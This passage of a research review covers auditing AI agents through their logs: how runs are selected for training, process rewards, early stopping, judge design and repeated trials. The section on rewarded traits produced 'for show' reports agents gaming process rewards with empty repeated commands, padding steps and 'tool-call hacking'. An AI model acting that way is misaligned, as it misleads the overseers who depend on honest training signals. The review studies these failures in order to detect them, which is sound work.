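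This supports the idea that a detailed plan helps, but it is weak evidence that a better-rated plan leads to better code. The coding test covered only five sets of cited papers, and an LLM judge gave the scores, even for whether the code could run. Apart from any difference in quality, the hindsight examples were also about 44% longer on average and tended to be more concrete. In one pair about recognising facial attributes, the hindsight plan specified the dataset, maximum model size and training method early on, while the foresight plan opened with a broad hypothesis. A coding agent might benefit from such details even if the research idea were no better.

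### Training on well-conducted runs

Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of a successful run as a starting point for a single attempt. Training on good runs, by contrast, is meant to have a lasting effect. Developers usually choose the runs to train on by outcome alone, keeping every run whose code passes the tests. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* examines whether also selecting the passing runs by process helps.

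The selection score combines seven measures that software can compute from the log. The two with the most weight are how far the agent's observations narrow over the run (30%) and how often its next action matches its stated intention (25%). Another is how the agent responds to an error, scored 0 if it repeats the same kind of action on the same files and 1 if it changes both.

The researchers kept only measures that ranked a passing run above a failed run on the same task more than half the time. The combined score ranked the passing run higher 73.2% of the time. Because both runs were on the same task, task difficulty does not explain the score's link with success. The 73.2% figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same comparison to help choose the measures.

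They then trained copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B on different sets of 1,024 passing runs, using the same settings each time, and tested each copy on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Passing runs used for training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Random selection | 24.8% |
| Lowest process scores | 21.8% |
| Highest process scores | 27.6% |
| High process scores, matched in length to the random selection | 27.0% |
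| Highest ratings from a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

The random selection is the outcome-only baseline. Selecting by process score beat it by 2.8 points, or 14 tasks. The researchers trained only one model on each set, so chance could explain a difference of that size. The 5.8-point gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sets is more convincing, but it may mostly show that bad examples do harm. In the lowest-scoring set, 64.3% of the runs had an obvious fault, such as repeating a failing command, compared with 1.0% in the highest-scoring set.

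The trained model also didn't pick up every trait of the runs it learned from. It took fewer steps than the model trained on random runs (50.7 on average, compared with 57.6), and its observations were more focused. But its own runs averaged only 0.192 for changing approach after an error, compared with 0.826 for its training runs and 0.267 for the model trained on random runs. Its better results therefore probably didn't come from a greater tendency to change approach after an error.

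### Rewarding useful reflection

Reinforcement learning lets developers reward or penalise a trait directly. Lu, Hou and colleagues, for example, penalised a search agent for repeating its queries. Reflection is harder to reward, because a model can easily write that it has reconsidered something without having done so. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reward only reflection that improves a piece of writing.

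A judge model finds each passage in which the writing model identifies a problem in its draft. The passage earns +1 if the problem is real, the proposed fix is suitable and the final text contains the fix. Otherwise it earns −1. The process reward P is the average over all such passages, and the answer reward A is 1 for a text better than a reference, 0.5 for an equal one and 0 for a worse one. The total is

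αA + (1 − α)P if A is above 0, and A otherwise,

where α sets the balance between the two. With equal weights, a text that beats the reference and has three useful reflections and one useless one earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If all its reflections were useless, it would earn 0, the same as a text that lost to the reference. A losing text gets no credit for its reflections at all.

The baseline was the same Qwen3-8B model with the same initial training, rewarded only for its answers.

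| Measure | Answer reward only | Answer and process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of reflection in writing tasks | 0.660 | 0.805 |
| Quality of reflection in research reports | 0.584 | 0.729 |
| Writing score (WritingBench) | 82.22 | 83.80 |
| Research report quality | 7.46 | 7.80 |
| Translation accuracy | 23.16 | 23.50 |

Reflection improved much more than the writing did, which is unsurprising because the measure of reflection uses the same criteria as the reward. The model's reasoning was about 20% shorter with the process reward, so longer thinking cannot explain the small gains in writing. But LLM judges supplied the rewards and did most of the evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect what such judges score highly.

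An earlier stage of training had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues first trained the model on 3,000 examples containing drafts, criticisms and revisions, and it scored 80.71 on WritingBench. A model trained on the same final texts without the reasoning scored 76.70. Removing the reasoning took out the planning as well as the reflection, so the four-point difference does not measure the value of reflection alone.

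### Cutting off training runs that have stalled

Another approach is to stop a model from learning from the parts of a run in which it made no progress. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which an agent must ask questions to find missing information, such as a hidden number. Belief deviation is the gap between what the agent believes and what the answers so far imply. For example, an agent has lost track of the evidence if it guesses 145 after learning that the number contains no 1, 2 or 3.

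Once an agent loses track, it tends to ask questions that give it no new information. This also harms training, because when the run fails, the algorithm attributes the failure to all the agent's actions and can penalise good early questions because of the aimless ones that followed. The method, called T³, therefore ends a training run that seems to have stalled. In number guessing, it ends the run after a guess that contradicts earlier feedback. In a task about identifying hidden circuits, it ends the run after three questions in a row that rule nothing out.

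The table shows the gain in points from adding T³ to each of three standard training algorithms that reward the outcome. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is old and small.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hidden circuits | +16.2 | +2.0 | +3.3 |
| Explain a puzzling situation | +8.1 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Guess a hidden number | +2.4 | +30.1 | +3.7 |
| Estimate a user's film preferences | +7.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
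| Recommend a film | +13.6 | +20.7 | +41.0 |

The largest gains are partly due to ordinary training making the model worse. Before training, the model recommended the right film 27.7% of the time. Ordinary training with GSPO lowered this to 14.7%, while training with T³ raised it to 55.7%. About 13 of the 41 points between the two methods therefore come from avoiding the decline caused by ordinary training.

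Ending training runs early can also help somewhat, even when the cuts are random. On the circuits task with PPO, a 10% chance of ending the run at each step raised accuracy from 61.7% to 69.0%, compared with 77.8% for T³. On this measure, a little under half of T³'s gain doesn't depend on detecting lost beliefs. With a 50% chance, runs ended too early and accuracy fell to 13.2%. On preference estimation, random cuts gained at most 2.7 points, while T³ gained 7.0.

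These results are good evidence that recognising a stalled run is useful during training. They do not show that stopping an agent in the same way while it is working would improve it, because T³ changes what the model learns from. The method helped a 3-billion-parameter model much less, and for film preferences the stopping rule used the hidden answer, which is available only in training.

### When agents produce a rewarded trait for show

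Rewarding a sign of good work can make that sign less reliable. If a judge rewards an agent for trying again after a failure, the agent can run the same test several times without changing anything, which will look like persistence in the log.

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of this kind in coding agents trained with three rewards. The outcome reward is 1 for solving the task and −1 for failing. The second reward depends on whether each stage of the work, such as finding the cause of a bug, met its stated goal. Software checks some of these goals and an LLM judge checks the rest. The third is a penalty for empty actions, such as repeated commands. Where all three apply, a step in a successful run receives 1.5 if its stage met the goal and 0.5 if it did not. In a failed run, the figures are −0.8 and −1.2. An empty action receives at most −1, whether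 the run succeeds or fails.

The researchers then repeated a short training run without the penalty.

| Version of the 9-billion-parameter agent | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% |
| Trained without the penalty | 49.4% |
| Trained with the penalty | 56.0% |

Without the penalty, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training. It learned to satisfy the judge with actions such as printing text to the screen and rereading files, which filled its context without helping to solve the task. With the penalty, this behaviour almost disappeared. The agent trained without the penalty still did better than the untrained one, so the stage rewards did not fail entirely. But an auditor who counted its attempts to retest would have greatly overestimated its improvement in diligence.

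Over 30 training steps, an agent rewarded only for the outcome improved for the first 15 and then fell back to about its starting level by step 20, while an agent trained with all three rewards kept improving. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because Wang and colleagues also changed how the training algorithm compares steps between runs. In longer training, the full method raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 44.0% to 64.2%. A much stronger 27-billion-parameter model rose only from 83.0% to 84.2%, though it gained 7.7 points on a benchmark of command-line tasks, where it had more room to improve. These figures compare each model with itself before this training, so they don't measure how much the process rewards added to ordinary training.

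Empty steps have appeared in other settings too. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models trained on mathematics added correct but unnecessary steps to get higher scores from a reward model, without getting more answers right.

An agent can also learn to perform research steps without using the results when its process isn't rewarded directly. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes "tool-call hacking" in research agents trained mainly on outcomes, where the training signal barely depends on whether an agent used the evidence it retrieved. In one extreme example, two agents received the same tool output. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information it wanted, while an agent trained to link its claims to evidence marked the output as unhelpful and tried another tool.

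## How should a trajectory evaluation be designed?

Auditors should decide what an evaluation is for before they score anything, because a score that suits one purpose can be useless for another. After that, most of the work is making comparisons fair, which requires several runs of the same task, a judge that doesn't know how the runs ended, and a baseline built from information that takes almost no effort to collect. The steps below are in the order an auditor would take them.

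### 1. Decide what the score is for

| Purpose | Example | Test that would justify the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Flag answers that are probably wrong | It improves predictions on new tasks beyond the visible result and the cost |
| Diagnosis | Find out why runs fail | Repairing the named fault changes the result more often than repairing another step |
| Selecting training data | Choose which passing runs to train on | The trained model beats one trained on a random selection of the same size |
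| Compliance | Check that the agent followed a policy | It catches nearly all violations that people have planted or confirmed |

The purpose also determines which errors matter, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. If an auditor is looking for coding agents that delete databases, there will be few alarms and a person can check each one, so the main danger is missing a case. An auditor who wants to know whether a habit is correlated with success must also limit false alarms, because both kinds of error distort the result.

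A compliance score doesn't need to predict success. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often customers talked agents into breaking company policy in τ-bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo reliably completed about the same share of tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

### 2. Read some runs and check the grader

An auditor should read some transcripts before measuring them, because they may not yet know what to measure. The UK AI Security Institute began its study of cybersecurity transcripts by reading failed attempts from ten tasks. It then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and then ran keyword searches and language-model scans for particular problems. The reading revealed that one model kept submitting refusals, and the length data showed the scale of the problem. About 30% of that model's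 transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of its messages in them were refusals.

The researchers criticised their own method because they had no fixed protocol for reading, scanned only some transcripts, one message at a time, and accepted the scan results as accurate. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the institute's staff, give a stricter procedure in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They advise reading a deliberate mix of runs, including suspiciously short successes and tasks with varying results, before writing any automatic check. People who can't see the automatic labels should then label a sample of runs, including some the check did not flag, to find what it missed.

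Kirgis and colleagues built a refusal detector that matched a researcher's labels 99.0% of the time on 400 samples. After looking at the results, they changed the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the new version with the same validation set. A fresh sample, which they themselves recommend, would have been a better test.

The auditor should also inspect the grader. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the written policy. Removing these tasks raised the share that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. Both percentages amount to about ten tasks, so agents had reliably solved almost none of the faulty ones. Models can help find faulty tasks, but their results need checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 faulty tasks, along with nine that the researchers considered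 sound. People also disagree about which tasks are faulty. An earlier manual review by Amazon reached the same verdict as the researchers on only 41 of the 50.

### 3. Make the record checkable

An ordinary log lists an agent's actions but not which passage supports which claim in its answer. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents store these links as they work. Their standard, called Auditable Autonomous Research, uses a graph of sources, reasoning steps and claims, and labels each link, for example as support or contradiction. It has four measures. Suppose the agent in the bridge example writes a short report with four claims and five citations:

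| Measure | Definition | Bridge report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims that a reader can trace to a source | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations in which the source supports the claim | 4 of 5, or 0.80 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses | 0 of 1, if it gives 1934 without mentioning the page that says 1931 |
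| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | 2 minutes |

The third measure is the most useful for studying revision, because a conflict between sources is often the reason an agent should revise its conclusion. It is also the hardest to calculate, since someone must first find all the conflicts. The proposed standard still needs a trial. Agents may reach an answer first and attach plausible links afterwards, so the graph should make claims easier to check but should not be taken as a record of how the model decided.

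A structured record can also help the judge. Kim and colleagues found that a list of each action, its input and its result worked better than the full, unstructured dialogue for measuring efficiency and hallucination.

### 4. Score what a step achieves, by any valid route

An auditor should count searches that return new relevant evidence and revisions that follow a refutation, because an agent can run many searches or write "wait" many times without achieving anything. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score searches in this way in *TRACE*, a framework for deep research agents that is unrelated to the TRACE of Kim and colleagues. The gain from a step is

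gain = max(0, similarity of this result to the right answer − highest similarity so far).

If the best result so far has a similarity of 0.40 and the next three have 0.55, 0.50 and 0.62, their gains are 0.15, 0 and 0.07. The agent can take any route to those results. But a result can be similar in meaning to the right answer without supporting it. A page that dates the bridge to 1931 may score almost as high as one that dates it to 1934.

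TRACE also measures recovery from planted misinformation by counting the steps until the agent next finds something useful. An agent could therefore count as recovered while still believing the false claim. To study revision, an auditor would have to check whether the agent stopped believing the claim.

The overall TRACE score combines efficiency with reasoning quality and is 0 whenever the final answer is wrong, so it cannot be evidence that process predicts correctness. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 30.0% of one set of questions correctly but had an average score of 0.55, which is hard to explain if wrong answers counted as 0. The published averages therefore probably cover only correct runs, which would mean that each agent's average comes from a different set of questions.

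Many process scores compare a run with one reference solution, which penalises agents that solve the task differently. For example, if the reference run finds a message by searching for the contact's name, an agent that searches by date loses points even though its choice was sound.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *DynSTEER* by building a map of necessary milestones:

1. A language model writes about six plans from the task description and the available tools, without seeing the reference solution.
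2. Software discards plans that are impossible, such as those that use tools that don't exist.
3. A milestone stays on the map only if more than half of the remaining plans include it. With six plans, it needs four.
4. A judge scores the stretch of the run leading to each milestone, so it has more context than a single step provides.

On one benchmark, the tool operations in these maps matched those in expert maps with an F1 score of 82.9%, but the maps missed about a quarter of the dangerous operations that the experts had listed. A majority vote can also make a popular step compulsory. For example, if four of six plans search by name, an agent that searches by date may again lose points.

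DynSTEER separated the average scores of four models more widely than scoring whole trajectories did, but a wider spread is not necessarily more accurate. In a test on only 39 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the two methods ranked two of the six pairs of models in opposite orders, and the comparison does not show which order was right.

Shi and colleagues also use the scores to decide when to stop a run, and estimate that this would have saved 17.7% of steps on one benchmark and 8.4% on the other. In one of their examples, a low stage score would have stopped an agent that went on to set a reminder correctly after several failed tool calls. Before using such a rule on live agents, an auditor should count how many successful runs it would have stopped early.

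### 5. Run each task several times

Running an agent several times on each task shows how much its results vary by chance. It also allows comparisons between runs of the same task, which matter because the relationship between success and traits such as run length can change once difficulty is held constant.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much benchmark scores vary by chance. It tested three open-weight models, all weaker than the best of December 2026, in two harnesses and at two randomness settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

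Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose the likeliest next word, did not remove the variation. Two runs at this setting began with the same 93 tokens about a Django bug. In one, the model then planned to "search" for the relevant code, looked in a single file, and later broke the code. In the other, it planned to "check" the relevant code, searched a whole directory, and fixed the bug.

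The number of attempts needed to compare two agents depends on the size of the difference:

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)².

Here n is the number of times each agent must attempt the whole benchmark, σ is the standard deviation of scores across attempts, and Δ is the true difference between the agents' scores. The constant 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine attempts per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

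Those figures apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 100 similar tasks, the variance would be about five times as large, so detecting a two-point difference would take about 45 attempts. These numbers don't include the uncertainty about whether the result would hold on different tasks.

To compare runs within a task, the auditor also needs tasks with mixed results, because a task that every run solves has no failed runs to compare with the successful ones. With five attempts per task in one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so about 37% had mixed results. For the stronger Devstral-2 in the other harness, the share was about 27%. Mixed results become more common with more attempts per task. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task on each attempt, two attempts give mixed results 18% of the time and eight give them 57% of the time.

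### 6. Hide the outcome and compare the judge with cheap information

The judge's input should exclude the grade, the answer key and any message that reveals whether the run passed, because a judge given the result can appear to predict it. The auditor should also test the judge on pairs of runs that are identical except for a fault planted in one of them, and check that it flags the fault only in that run, since a judge that flags everything will also catch every planted fault.

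Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a trait appears in successful and failed runs. The next step is to calculate a risk ratio, the success rate with the trait divided by the success rate without it. A regression can then adjust for differences between tasks and models. None of these methods shows that the trait causes success.

If the evaluation is meant to predict results, the baseline should include the visible result, the cost and simple counts such as the number of searches. The judge is worth paying for only if it improves on this baseline. The auditor should make the comparison on tasks that were not used to design the rubric or fit the statistical model. All runs of a task must stay together when the data are split, because otherwise the model can learn which tasks are easy, and its predictions will look as if they were based on the quality of the work.

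### 7. Change the evidence

To learn whether a cited source affected the conclusion, the auditor has to withdraw or reverse the evidence, as Zhang and Li did with gene data. The auditor also has to repeat the unchanged version, because answers can differ by chance.

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with biomedical agents in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*. Faulty graphics processors had produced slightly wrong numbers without an error message, and some of these errors changed the results of a document search. The researchers gave the same agent either the correct or the corrupted search scores, then compared the documents it read, the sentences it cited and its verdict on a scientific claim. They ran the agent twice with the correct scores to measure how much its behavior varied when the scores were the same.

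They tested two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 3 4B, on 27 cases in which the corruption had changed the search results. For seven combinations of model and case, the citations changed in the same way in all eight rounds while the verdict stayed the same. All seven involved just two claims, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. In one case, Gemma cited a different sentence in each version, and neither supported the claim, but it gave the right verdict both times. An auditor who checked only verdicts would have missed both the change and the poor citations.

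The repeated correct runs also helped avoid mistaking ordinary variation between runs for an effect of corrupted scores. In a larger set that the researchers had not selected for changed search results, corrupted scores changed the citations in 5 of 382 comparisons, while two runs with identical correct scores differed in 8 of 382.

Another of their experiments shows why the auditor must restore the agent's history as well as its data. An agent was choosing which compounds to test for heart risks, and faulty predictions had changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it corrected none of those decisions. Returning the agent to its state before it read the file and then supplying verified predictions corrected all 39.

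### A worked audit: does revision predict correctness?

One open problem in log analysis, according to Dubois and colleagues, is finding which patterns in transcripts predict outcomes. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a research agent's outcomes can be predicted from how it revises its conclusions. The agent attempts 100 questions with known short answers, eight times each, for a total of 800 runs. All the results below are invented.

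The auditor first writes a coding rule. A run contains a revision if it meets all four conditions:

1. The agent states an answer specific enough to be wrong.
2. A later tool output contradicts that answer, and the judge can quote the passage.
3. The agent then states a different answer that is incompatible with the first.
4. The agent does not return to the first answer before finishing.

The change from 1931 to 1934 in the bridge run meets all four. The judge uses a separate label when an agent changes its answer without contrary evidence, but no agent does this in the example runs.

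The judge first looks for contrary evidence with the later steps hidden, so that the agent's reaction cannot influence the label. In a second pass, it reads the later steps to check whether the agent's answer changed. The judge has no access to the answer key. Two people label a sample of runs, including some in which the judge found no contrary evidence. The sample comes from questions that the auditor did not use to write the rule.

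| What happened in the run | Runs | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrary evidence appeared | 440 | 330 | 330 (75%) |
| Contrary evidence appeared and the agent revised | 200 | 30 | 120 (60%) |
| Contrary evidence appeared and the agent kept its answer | 160 | 48 | 48 (30%) |

Comparing runs that had a revision with all other runs is misleading, because in 440 of the 600 other runs the agent had no contrary evidence to respond to, usually because its first answer was right. This comparison makes revising look slightly harmful, since runs with a revision were right 60% of the time and the others 63% of the time (378 of 600).

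A fairer comparison uses only the 360 runs with contrary evidence. Among these, agents that revised their conclusions were right twice as often as those that did not (risk ratio 2.0). Differences in question difficulty may still explain part of that gap, since contrary evidence is easier to act on when the right answer is easy to find.

The auditor therefore looks at the 45 questions on which the agent revised its answer in some runs and kept it in others. On these questions, 55 of the 110 runs with a revision were right (50%), compared with 35 of the 100 runs without one (35%). Averaging the difference question by question also gives 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 28. Revision is therefore associated with correctness on the same question, but only about half as strongly as in the pooled figures. The interval is wide because there are only 45 questions, and adding questions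 would narrow it more reliably than adding runs to the same ones.

The "right at first" column shows that revision corrected 120 wrong answers and made 30 right ones wrong. In the runs where revision made the answer wrong, either the contrary passage was wrong or the agent misread it. An auditor who credited every revision would have rewarded those runs too.

The auditor then builds a baseline by fitting a model on 80 questions and using it to predict the results on the other 20, repeating this until every question has been in the test group once.

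| Information used | AUC on new questions |
|---|---|
| Number of searches, tokens used and share of new documents | 0.70 |
| The same, plus whether the agent revised | 0.70 |
| The same, plus whether contrary evidence appeared and how the agent responded | 0.76 |

Knowing only that the agent revised its conclusion adds nothing, because runs with and without a revision have similar success rates. Separating runs with no contrary evidence from runs where the agent ignored such evidence adds 0.06, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.10. If the judge is expensive, the auditor might use it only on runs that look doubtful based on the counters, and would then need to measure the gain on those runs.

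Finally, the auditor tests whether the agent responds to the evidence itself. For 30 questions, the auditor rewinds runs to just before the contrary passage appeared and lets the agent continue eight times in each condition.

| Version | Agent dropped its first answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Passage left in place | 56% | 47% |
| Passage left in place, repeated | 54% | 46% |
| Passage removed | 14% | 30% |

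The two identical versions differ by no more than two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the much larger effect of removing the passage. The passage evidently causes most of the revisions, and seeing it makes the final answers more accurate. Some of that gain may come from useful facts in the passage rather than from revising. The experiment also doesn't show that the agent should revise more readily. An instruction to do so would need its own test with the same model and questions, because it could make the agent spoil more correct answers as well as fix more wrong ones.
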